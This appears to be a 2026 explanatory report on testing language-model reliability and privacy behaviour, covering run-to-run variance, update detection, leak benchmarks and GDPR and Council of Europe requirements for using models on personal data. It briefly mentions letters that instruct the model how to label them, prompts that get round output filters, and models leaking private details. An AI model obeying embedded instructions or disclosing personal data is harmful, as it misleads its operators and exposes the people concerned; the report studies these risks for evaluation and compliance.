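The effective number of labels is 2^H, where H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. This number is 1 when the model always gives the same label and 2 when its answers are split evenly between two labels. The total variation distance between the two wordings is 0.3. The framework also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Both measures range from 0 to 1, but the divergence here is only 0.09, so an alarm threshold set for one measure won't suit the other.

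If the model marks a letter urgent in 90 per cent of runs, the share marked urgent would differ by at least 0.1 between two batches of 20 runs about four times in ten, even though the letter is unchanged. These distances can't be negative, so averaging them over many letters doesn't remove the noise. Kaplan measures this noise with a null test, which compares two batches from the same unchanged system.

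The framework can also test a safeguard. Suppose the office adds the instruction "if in doubt, mark it urgent", with these results per 1,000 letters:

| | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 45 | 135 |

The instruction prevents 75 per cent of the misses but triples the false alarms. It is worth having if it reduces the expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the loss it causes. Here it does so if a missed letter causes more than 30 times as much loss as a false alarm.

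Garcia-Lorite and Merino's experiments used only one small Gemini model, one borrower and one question about albums, so they illustrate the method but do not prove its value. They acknowledge that the many runs cost money and that no single number of runs suits every task. In one condition, increasing the number of runs from 50 to 300 raised the number of different albums from 7 to 11.

The framework also examines one prompt at a time, whereas the office cares about its letters as a whole. With a budget of 3,000 runs and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same letter, running 300 letters ten times each gives only about as much information as 366 independent letters. Running 3,000 letters once would give a much more precise estimate of the overall failure rate, though staff would have ten times as many letters to label. A reasonable compromise is to run most letters once and repeat a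 smaller set.

### After an update

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that organisations write down the behaviour they require and reject updates that fall short. Organisations would test each kind of risk separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. The office might require a new version to catch every gas leak in a fixed set of letters, whatever its overall accuracy. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set the thresholds and how many runs to use.

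Kaplan's work helps an organisation work out how small a change its test can detect. A test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the old and new versions of a model are tested on 300 letters, and only one version is correct on 10 per cent of them. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then √(0.10/300), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the test can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many letters. An organisation that reports finding no change should therefore always state how large a change its test could have missed.

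Rates of rare failures are even harder to compare. Kaur calculates that an organisation needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The office may not know that an update has happened. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 language model services for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes from shifts in the probabilities of the first token, or nearly one per service per year. They found none among OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 of the 37 involved open models that other companies were hosting. No provider confirmed a particular change, and the method doesn't show whether a change affects anything a customer would notice. It costs very little to run, but only 23 per cent of the services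 they could reach through one large marketplace supplied the probabilities it needs.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the system is live, the office needs both to rerun a fixed set of letters every month and to have staff check a random sample of new ones. If the share of letters marked urgent rises from 10 to 14 per cent in January, the cause may be frozen pipes or a change in the system. If the fixed letters still get the same labels, frozen pipes are the more likely cause.

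Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measuring the distance from either the previous period or the original baseline. The baseline is safer for detecting slow drift. A shift of 0.02 a month may never set off an alarm that compares each month only with the previous one, but it could add up to 0.24 over a year.

Staff should concentrate on letters that the model marked as not urgent, because any missed emergency will be among them. If they check 100 of these at random each month and find no missed emergencies in a year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25 per cent on the rate of missed emergencies among these letters, at 95 per cent confidence, provided that neither the system nor the mix of letters has changed.

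Checks on live work can also reveal faults that prepared tests miss. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its products in March and April 2026 made Claude's work worse for some users, though the models had not changed. One was a system prompt line that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it, but broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, although Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

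### Letters that nobody foresaw

All the bounds above apply only to letters like those in the sample. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless we have good reason to think the two are alike. Suppose 2 per cent of next year's letters concern a new heating system that no past letter mentions, and all of them are urgent. If the model misses them all, it will fail 1,000 times, twice the apparent limit of 500 from the test.

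A random sample can also miss existing kinds of letter. A kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 letters, about 50 a year, has a 74 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 300.

The office can write difficult cases itself, such as a letter that mentions a smell of gas only in its last line, or one where the tenant tells the model how to label it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call these stress scenarios. Like the difficult prompts in developers' tests, they can expose a fault but don't show how often it will occur in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from outputs alone, but only for a range of prompts the researchers define beforehand.

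An impact assessment can use the office's bounds as evidence about the letters the office expects, but it also needs a plan for unexpected ones. Monitoring will catch a new kind of failure only after the model has mishandled some letters. A tenant with a gas leak therefore needs a way to reach a person without depending on the model's label.

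## How predictably do models handle personal data?

Tenants' letters contain names, illnesses, debts and family disputes. A model can sort every letter correctly and still mishandle this information, in at least four ways:

- repeating personal data from its training text
- making false statements about real people
- disclosing in one setting what someone shared in another
- answering people differently because of their name, dialect or other traits

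Testers can sometimes forecast how often, on average, a model will handle personal data in a particular way, but forecasting how it will handle one person's data is much harder.

### Repeating personal data from training

A language model can memorise part of its training text and reproduce it word for word, and this is much more likely if the text appeared many times. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measured the effect with emails from the energy company Enron, which are public and form part of a known training set. Over 63 runs, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that appeared once in the training text, or about 1 in 600. Of the 4,422 addresses that appeared at least 50 times, they recovered 1,191, or about 1 in 4. The rate hardly changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. An address can easily appear that often, because every reply to an email may copy the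 sender's signature.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that, in a family of older open models, larger models repeated more personal information word for word, and phone numbers were much harder to memorise than email addresses.

These experiments tried to make models repeat training text, which few users do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared such attempts with prompts made of ordinary sentences, using three open models whose training text is public. With ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 with targeted prompts. These rates cover all kinds of text, so the rates for personal data could be quite different.

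Anyone who can count how often an address appears in the training text can roughly predict how the model will handle similar addresses. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see that text. If they test the model once and the answer contains no personal data, that is weak evidence that it won't reveal any later. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that text missing from a model's most probable answer may still appear when the model answers many times.

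### False statements about real people

The chatbot that blamed a German court reporter for crimes he had covered made a different kind of error. Barberá and Popa-Fabre attribute this error to how models represent words. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar surroundings, so a name that often appears near descriptions of crimes becomes associated with those crimes.

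An association of this kind doesn't record who did what. The reporter's and defendant's names both appeared near the crime, so a model that relied only on nearness couldn't tell their roles apart. Nearness can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also use word order and grammar, and they often do distinguish a reporter from a defendant. Barberá and Popa-Fabre base their account on how training works in general, not on an examination of that chatbot. Their account suggests that the people most at risk are those whose names often appear beside events they weren't responsible for, such as lawyers, judges, witnesses and victims.

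The case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. General error rates, such as the rate of fabricated facts in OpenAI's deployment simulation, are a poor guide to errors about people because they cover every subject. A useful forecast of those errors would need a sample of names in the proportions that users ask about them, with separate rates for famous people, obscure people and people who share a name. It would also need facts to check the answers against, which are hard to find for someone with little public record.

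### Disclosing in one setting what someone shared in another

A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's landlord. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, builds on such expectations, holding that the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing it on is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it was shared. Because a fact may be appropriate to share with some recipients but not others, a test of a model has to label each fact separately for each recipient.

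*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants that remember earlier conversations leak personal details. The researchers invented ten people and gave models about 147 details on each as memories. The models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled which details each task needed, and the researchers kept only the labels that were the same under three simulated attitudes to privacy. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared in any message where it didn't belong. In one leak, a message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

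GPT-5 leaked 0.1 per cent of details after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure was 25.1 per cent. Part of this growth is simple arithmetic. If a detail has a probability p of leaking in each message, the chance that it leaks at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a probability of 1 per cent per message, the chance over 40 messages is 33 per cent.

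Five runs would have left the figure at 9.6 per cent if GPT-5 had leaked the same details every time, and raised it to about 40 per cent if every detail had been equally likely to leak. The real figure lies between these, so some details probably leak regularly and others only occasionally.

Excluding GPT-5, which is now an old model, the share of details leaked over five runs ranged from 14.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 69.1 per cent for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked less partly because it gave less information overall, and it included only 44 per cent of the details its tasks needed.

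### Hints, combinations and shared assistants

Newer models are much better at not naming a sensitive fact, but they still reveal it through related details. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) had five models answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings on behalf of invented users. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes doesn't mention the condition, but it asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the recipient can guess.

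Each model wrote five replies per case, and another model made three guesses about the sender from each reply. The table shows how often at least one reply stated the sensitive fact or allowed a correct guess, after subtracting the guesses that were also right when the assistant had no sensitive memories.

| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Stated, told to protect privacy | Guessed, ordinary instructions | Guessed, told to protect privacy |
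|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

A real hotel clerk would probably guess private facts less often, because the guessing model had instructions to look for them. Still, a test that only searches messages for the word "diabetes" would give GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect score.

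An assistant can also reveal private information that its user gave it only in pieces, across several conversations. One conversation might contain the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third the fact that the code belongs to a counselling programme. If later asked for a packing list, the assistant might mention the counselling. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 cases of this kind and ran them mainly on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model stated the full secret in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory software, and in 22.9 per cent when it received every earlier conversation in full. Checking each memory as the assistant saves it wouldn't prevent this, because each one is harmless alone.

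Workplace assistants may serve many people at once. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 office decisions, such as assigning work or scheduling events. Even with strong privacy instructions, a single assistant with access to everyone's information passed on between 19.3 per cent (GPT-6 Astra) and 49.5 per cent (Kimi K2.5) of the details it should have left out. These figures include details it gathered for the decision, whether or not they appeared in the final answer. Giving each employee a separate agent reduced the percentage on average, but the agents then missed more of the information they needed.

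Whether the assistant passed on a personal detail depended most on the detail's relevance to the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the assistant passed on only 0.2 per cent of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason why someone can't attend a meeting.

The highest leak rates come from agents that work across a user's email, calendar and other applications. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 tasks, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. On average, the models leaked something in 67.9 per cent of tasks, ranging from 13.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had searched for tasks that caused other models to leak, so they treat these figures as a ranking, not as estimates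 for ordinary use.

### Can these leaks be forecast?

The published rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers count repeated runs differently. The last column below shows the result each counting rule would give if a detail had a 10 per cent chance of leaking in each run of one task.

| Test | Runs | Counts as a leak if it happens in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5 | any run | 41% |
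| Huang and colleagues | 5 | any run | 41% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3 | any run | 27% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 1 | that run | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | at least two runs | 3% |

An organisation can forecast how often its model will mishandle personal data by multiplying the rate per message by its message volume, but it can only get that rate by testing its own system. The rate may change after further training, even on harmless examples. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful can start to share private memories where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

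The kinds of fact a model leaks are easier to predict than the rate at which it leaks them. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 98 pairings of a sensitive fact with a task, and the two models' leak rates correlated at 0.71. Gupta and colleagues also found that private details leaked mostly when they were close to the subject of the task. A housing office could use this to decide what to test first, because a reply about a repair is more likely to reveal a tenant's disability, which may affect the visit, than their religion.

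### Answering people differently

Arcuschin and colleagues measured this for hiring, loans and university admissions, using the paired applications described earlier. Most of the effects were small, and not every model showed the same ones, so an employer can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

An average difference can also hide how many decisions depend on the trait. The 3.7-point gap between religions in Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals could arise if changing the religion on 1,000 applications turned 60 rejections into approvals and 23 approvals into rejections. The net difference would be 37 approvals, but 83 decisions would have changed, some of them by chance.

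Dialect is harder to test because rewriting a request in another dialect changes its wording, spelling and often its length, any of which can affect the answer. A fair test would compare the effect of changing the dialect with the effect of ordinary rewordings in the original dialect. If both change 8 per cent of decisions, the test would still need to check whether changing the dialect shifts decisions consistently in one direction.

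A model with memory can react to more than a user's name. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user's beliefs, identity, health or job, then asked questions whose answers shouldn't depend on them. On 200 such cases, the median model failed 97 per cent of the time by adjusting its answer to suit the user. In another 200 cases, where the stored facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, the median failure rate was 53 per cent. As with Goel and Gurevych's tasks, the researchers had selected cases that made models fail, so these rates far overstate how often models would fail on everyday questions. But the results show that two people who type the same question may get different answers because of what the assistant remembers about them.

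### Low rates and large numbers

A failure rate per answer is a poor guide to how many people a system will harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and 1 in 10,000 contains a serious falsehood. Those 1,000 false answers a day might concern 1,000 different people or nearly all concern one court reporter, and the two cases need different remedies even though the failure rate is the same.

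The risk to one person also grows as more people ask about them. If 1 per cent of answers about a job applicant are false, and 100 employers ask about the applicant, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one employer receives a false answer.

### Correcting a failure that comes and goes

When a model makes the same false statement every time, the person it concerns can show it to the provider, and the provider can check whether a correction has worked. Both are much harder if the statement appears in only 5 per cent of answers. A provider that asks the question ten times has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it. By the rule of three, the provider would need about 3,000 answers without the false statement to rule out a remaining rate of 1 in 1,000, and these would cover only one wording of the question.

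Personal data is legally supposed to be accurate, but a model has no single record of a person that someone could edit. The UK's data protection regulator said in draft guidance that correcting or erasing data "may not be possible without retraining the model" (quoted in Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026, *FORGETMENOT*). A provider can instead block answers that contain a person's name, but this also blocks true statements and answers about other people with the same name.

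An empty memory page doesn't prove that an assistant no longer has a user's personal details, although its memory should be easier to correct than the model because the two are separate. Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using two invented users. The memories that users could see contained about 20 per cent fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants disclosed, but all five still revealed some details afterwards. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used only two users.

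People also have to know about a failure before they can ask anyone to correct it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that people often can't find out whether or how a system has used their data. If an assistant mentions a tenant's illness in 1 of every 50 messages to a landlord, the landlord may have the only copy of the message that disclosed it, and running the same request again would have only a 2 per cent chance of reproducing the disclosure.

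## What must be shown before a model may be used on personal data?

An electricity supplier gets 200,000 customer emails a year. It wants a language model to read them and prioritise urgent ones, such as a report of a sparking meter or a message from someone whose oxygen machine has lost power. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the supplier is the controller. It needs a legal ground before the model reads any emails, and it must be able to show that the ground applies. Much of what it must show depends on how the model will behave.

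The GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interest. A company is likely to consider legitimate interest when it can't practically ask everyone for consent. The supplier could ask its customers, but not the neighbours and sick parents those customers write about.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of the EU's national regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI after the Irish regulator asked it to. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a controller must meet three conditions and document how it does so:

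1. The controller or someone else has a legitimate interest in the processing.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override it.

The board wrote the opinion for regulators, who apply it case by case. It sets no error rate that a system must stay below.

Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a council's housing office would normally need the public task ground instead. Legitimate interest alone also isn't enough for health data and other special categories, which need a separate justification under Article 9 of the GDPR. A mention of an oxygen machine can be health data, and the supplier can't predict which customers will write about such things, so it has to plan for health data even if it never asks for any.

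### A specific interest

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives three examples that may qualify: developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system.

Uncertainty about a model's behaviour does little harm at this step, but a vague answer causes problems later. "Using AI to improve customer service" is hard to test because almost any result could count as an improvement. If the supplier instead writes that it wants to reach customers in danger within an hour, it can measure whether the model helps.

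A language model also makes it easy to go beyond the stated interest, since the same model that sorts emails could also score each customer's mood or guess who is about to switch supplier. For their report, Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed organisations that build or use these systems. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (PPC Land, 2026), an article on a marketing news site, summarises their finding that organisations often reuse data they already hold to make the business case for a language model, and that this becomes harder to justify under legitimate interest as the uses grow beyond the original purpose.

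### Is the model necessary, and everything it reads?

Under the necessity test, the processing must serve its purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The first part calls for evidence of how the model behaves, because a model that misses most urgent emails doesn't serve the supplier's purpose. For the second, the model must be compared with less intrusive alternatives.

Suppose the supplier tries three systems on the same 300 urgent emails:

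| System | Personal data it receives | Urgent emails caught |
|---|---|---|
| List of keywords | Email text | 246 (82%) |
| Language model | Email text without names and addresses | 282 (94%) |
| Language model | Full email and two years of account history | 285 (95%) |

The gap between the keywords and either model is too large to be chance, so the supplier has good evidence that a model does something the simpler method can't. The evidence for using the account history is much weaker, and the history may help a little or not at all. Suppose 9 emails were caught only with the history and 6 only without it. The difference is then 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.5 points worse to 3.5 points better.

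The supplier bears the burden of proof, because the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply. An inconclusive test therefore doesn't justify giving the model more data. The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data and whether it is proportionate to the interest.

The board refers to two standards for how well a less intrusive alternative must work. In one paragraph it compares alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote it quotes a 2008 opinion by Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, on a German register of foreign residents. He thought an alternative need only "perform adequately", even if the more intrusive system was more effective or convenient. If a larger test confirmed that using the account history catches 3 per cent more urgent emails, the supplier could argue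 under the first standard that it needs the history. Under the second it probably couldn't, if 94 per cent is adequate. The first standard also depends more on precise measurement, since small differences in performance can decide the outcome.

Technical safeguards can also help a controller meet this test. For example, the controller can remove names before the emails reach the model, though a description of someone's illness and street may still identify them.

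### Weighing the risks

The third condition is a balancing exercise, and unpredictable behaviour matters most here. The EDPB asks regulators to consider the kind of data, how the organisation will use the system, and how severe and how likely the consequences could be. Possible consequences include discrimination at work, damage to someone's reputation and financial loss. Regulators should also consider the benefits to the people concerned.

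The supplier can describe severity without any test. If the model puts an email about an oxygen machine last, someone could die. Likelihood is harder to estimate. Missing 18 emails out of 300 is a rate of 6 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 9 per cent. If 4,000 emails a year are urgent, the model would miss between roughly 150 and 370 of them. An honest balance would use the upper figure, or at least show that the lower one gives the same result.

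Some people can also end up worse off even when the average improves. Suppose staff currently read emails in order and every email waits a day. With the model, staff read 94 per cent of urgent emails within ten minutes, but the other 6 per cent drop to the back of the queue and wait three days. The average wait for an urgent email falls from 24 hours to under 5, but about 240 customers a year, some of them in danger, wait three times as long as before.

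The supplier could try to predict which customers those will be, but that is very difficult. It could instead have staff read every email within a day, whatever label the model gives it, so that a missed email would wait no longer than it does now. The second option is far easier to defend because it works even if the forecast of the model's behaviour is wrong. Limiting the model's access to data is easier to defend for the same reason. A model that never receives a customer's payment history can't disclose it, so the supplier doesn't need to measure a leak rate.

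When people's interests seem to outweigh the controller's, the controller may add such safeguards to change the result. However, the board warns that measures the law already requires don't count. The GDPR already requires the supplier to collect no more data than necessary, so the supplier can't count doing so as an added safeguard.

Some safeguards must themselves be shown to work. The EDPB mentions filters that stop a model from producing personal data in its answers. Barberá and Popa-Fabre, as quoted by PPC Land, call filtering memorised text "ineffective at preventing training data leakage", because people can write prompts that get round the filter. These positions are compatible if the filter only has to prevent accidental leaks. The supplier's own staff have little reason to attack the system, but some users of a public chatbot do. A controller that relies on a filter should therefore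 test it against the kinds of users the system will have.

### What people can reasonably expect

People's reasonable expectations matter a good deal in this balance. A customer who emails an electricity company expects someone to read the message, and probably wouldn't be surprised that software sorts it first. But they might be very surprised if the model inferred depression from the tone of three emails and a note of this came up on the next call.

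The legal test is whether people can expect their data to go through this kind of processing for this purpose, not whether they can predict a model's exact words. Predictability still matters, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider those expectations in light of the model's specific capabilities, and a controller that doesn't know what its model tends to infer can't tell people what to expect.

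A supplier can make the processing easier to describe by limiting what the system does with the model's answer. If the supplier keeps only the label "urgent" or "not urgent" and deletes everything else the model writes, it can describe the processing accurately in one sentence. A controller can usually predict what its system will do with an output more reliably than it can predict the output itself.

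A privacy notice doesn't settle the matter. Leaving information out can count against a controller, but the board says that meeting the transparency rules isn't sufficient in itself to make processing expected. It lists other things that matter:

- whether people knew they had given personal data so that the model could adapt its answers to them
- whether the data affect only the service to that person or change the service for all customers
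- whether there is a direct link between the person and the controller

The customer's neighbour has no such link to the supplier. Facebook's users did have one to Meta, but in a 2023 case against the company, the Court of Justice still doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it. The supplier could ask a sample of customers what they think happens to their emails. Their answers wouldn't decide what is reasonable to expect, but they would be better evidence than the supplier's guess.

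### Fairness and accuracy

Whatever the legal ground, processing must also be fair. The board describes unfair processing as "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person. A model's processing can be unfair in the first two ways without anyone intending it. Customers who write in a second language might describe a burning smell in words the model treats as less urgent, and an overall rate of 94 per cent would not reveal this.

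To find out, the supplier has to compare groups, which may mean using more personal data, such as which language a customer speaks at home. The EDPB accepts that a controller may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if it clearly states this purpose and couldn't achieve it with synthetic or anonymous data. Invented emails could replace real ones for a first test, but they are less useful for finding faults that nobody anticipated.

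It is less clear whether pure chance is unfair. If two customers report the same fault and a random draw puts one of them first, the draw discriminates against neither. This hardly matters when the difference is a ten-minute wait, but a worse result is hard to justify when someone applies for a job or a loan and the same application would have succeeded on another run. A controller could refer a case to a person whenever repeated runs give different results.

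In its draft guidelines on language models, the Council of Europe applies the accuracy principle to what a model generates as well as to the data it receives. A false statement that a model generates about an identifiable person can itself be personal data. If a customer emails to ask for more time and the model summarises the email as "customer refuses to pay", the summary is inaccurate even if 97 per cent of the other summaries are right. A low error rate does help to show that the supplier took reasonable care.

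A supplier can reduce the risk of inaccurate records by recording the output as the model's classification rather than as a fact about the customer. For example, "The model marked this email as a payment refusal on 3 March" may be accurate even if "the customer refuses to pay" is not. This only helps if staff treat the label as a guess and keep the original email to check it against.

### Answering for a model someone else built

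The supplier will probably buy its model from a technology company, which will keep most of the evidence about how the model was built. Even so, the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys a model to check appropriately that the developer didn't process personal data unlawfully. The check should cover where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. How detailed it must be depends on the risks to the people whose data went into the model. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. This declaration may help but isn't conclusive.

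The deployer has a practical reason to care whether a model was trained lawfully. A regulator that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model itself, and a business that depends on the model may then lose it.

The board accepts a developer's claim that its model contains no personal data only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that such data could come out in answers to queries, whether or not anyone intended it. The board gives no number for "insignificant", so it is unclear how low an upper limit on the probability of a leak a test that finds no leaks would have to set. Even if the model met this standard, the GDPR would still cover the emails the supplier feeds into it.

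Any buyer could usefully ask for the documents that the board wants to see in support of a claim of anonymity. These include reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. The board also recommends settling each company's role and responsibilities before the processing starts.

Such documents go out of date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual records about models are snapshots, and that technical logs often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. It proposes a time-stamped record of events and decisions that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. With such a record, the supplier could show a regulator that it changed the instructions on 4 May, after tests on 2 May, with a named manager's approval.

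An audit trail is good evidence of what an organisation did, but much weaker evidence of why the model produced a particular answer. It can't show how the model will behave next month. It can also become a privacy risk if it stores every email in full.

### The impact assessment

The controller collects all of this evidence in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the processing, evaluate whether it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains after these measures, the controller must consult its regulator before processing begins. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

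*AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025), which Barberá wrote for the EDPB, offers guidance for language models. It traces the flow of data separately for different ways of supplying a model. According to PPC Land, its three worked examples are a customer service assistant, a system that monitors students' progress and a travel planner.

Practice seems to fall short of this. Several of the organisations that Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed tried to fix risks without first estimating how likely or severe they were. An organisation that never estimates likelihood can't weigh the risks. Some, including large technology companies, treated data security as all that data protection requires. The interviews covered a limited group, most of whom wanted to stay anonymous, so they don't show how common these habits are.

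In a useful assessment entry, the supplier would name the model version and instructions, report that the system missed 18 of 300 urgent emails from last winter, and give a range of 4 to 9 per cent for the miss rate. The supplier would also state that nobody had tested emails in Polish, what result would make it switch the system off, and who has the authority to do so. An entry such as "The model may make mistakes; staff will monitor it" would be of little use, whereas a regulator can check these specific statements, as can the supplier when the model changes.

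### The Council of Europe's treaty

A second set of rules comes from the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981, and several countries outside Europe have joined it. The modernised version, Convention 108+, needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 34 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026).

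Article 10 of the modernised treaty requires controllers to examine the likely effect of processing on people's rights before they start. The treaty's committee has been drafting guidelines on how this applies to LLM-based systems. In the May 2026 version, the Council of Europe argues that a single assessment before launch isn't enough and calls for continuous evaluation, partly because a model's outputs vary.

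The conclusion that testing should continue is sound, but changes in the supplier's model, instructions and emails are a better reason for it than variable output. If none of these ever changed, one large enough test would do, even with variable output. A die also gives varying results, but someone who has rolled it 10,000 times has no need to keep rolling. According to the draft, some risks may also emerge only after deployment.

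Under the draft, carrying out an assessment also doesn't make the processing lawful. If safeguards can't reduce the risks enough, the committee says the processing "should not be initiated", or the controller should suspend, redesign or abandon it. For example, if the supplier wanted the model to disconnect customers who seemed unwilling to pay, a mistake could cut off someone's medical equipment, and the supplier might have no way to show that such mistakes would be rare enough. In that case, on the committee's approach, the supplier shouldn't start automatic disconnections, though it could still let the model draft a recommendation for a person to check.

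Under the draft, where privacy conflicts with other aims, such as accuracy or convenience, controllers should record how they weighed them. If the conflict creates a significant risk, they should give priority to protecting people's rights. For this, the draft refers to HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its criteria are how serious an effect would be, how many people it would reach, how probable it is and whether anyone could reverse it. Reversibility is especially useful when probability is uncertain, because it separates errors the supplier can correct, such as placing an email too low in the queue, from harms it can't undo, such as an injury.

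The committee revised the draft on 26 August 2026. PPC Land reports that the new version adds stages for significant changes to a system and for shutting it down. It also asks controllers to do the following:

- test the complete system, not just the model, before launch and after any significant change
- include attempts to plant malicious instructions or extract data, and errors that spread from one agent to another
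- keep permission to read data separate from permission to change, send or delete it
- have a person with real authority review actions that could have serious or irreversible effects
- leave long-term memory off by default unless it serves a specific purpose and the controller has dealt with the risks
- avoid treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable audit record

The last point fits the evidence that a chain of thought can omit what influenced an answer. The duty to retest can be hard to meet because a customer may not know that its provider has changed a model.

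The committee says its guidelines interpret the treaty and create no new duties. It was due to consider them again at its mid-November 2026 plenary, but it is unclear whether the committee adopted them there.

### What the Irish regulator sees

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator in the EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews the regulator's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. AI cases increased significantly over that period, partly because of generative AI.

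The supervision described in the review is voluntary and separate from formal investigations. Companies bring a product to the regulator before launch, and officials try to identify serious risks while the design can still change. The commission comments on transparency, legal grounds, the right to object, the amount of data collected, children and automated decisions. It gives legal grounds the most space.

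Dealing with companies at this stage has an advantage, because a feature is easier to remove before millions of people use it. But the regulator then has to judge behaviour that nobody has yet seen in real use, relying largely on what the company tells it. Forecasts from simulated deployment would help, as would a record of whether the company's earlier forecasts came true.

A more recent case concerns AI agents with access to people's private messages. The Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that it had raised critical concerns with several global companies in recent weeks. Some had planned to train their models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The commission told them this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about not training on special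 category data, such as health records, although talks on that continue.

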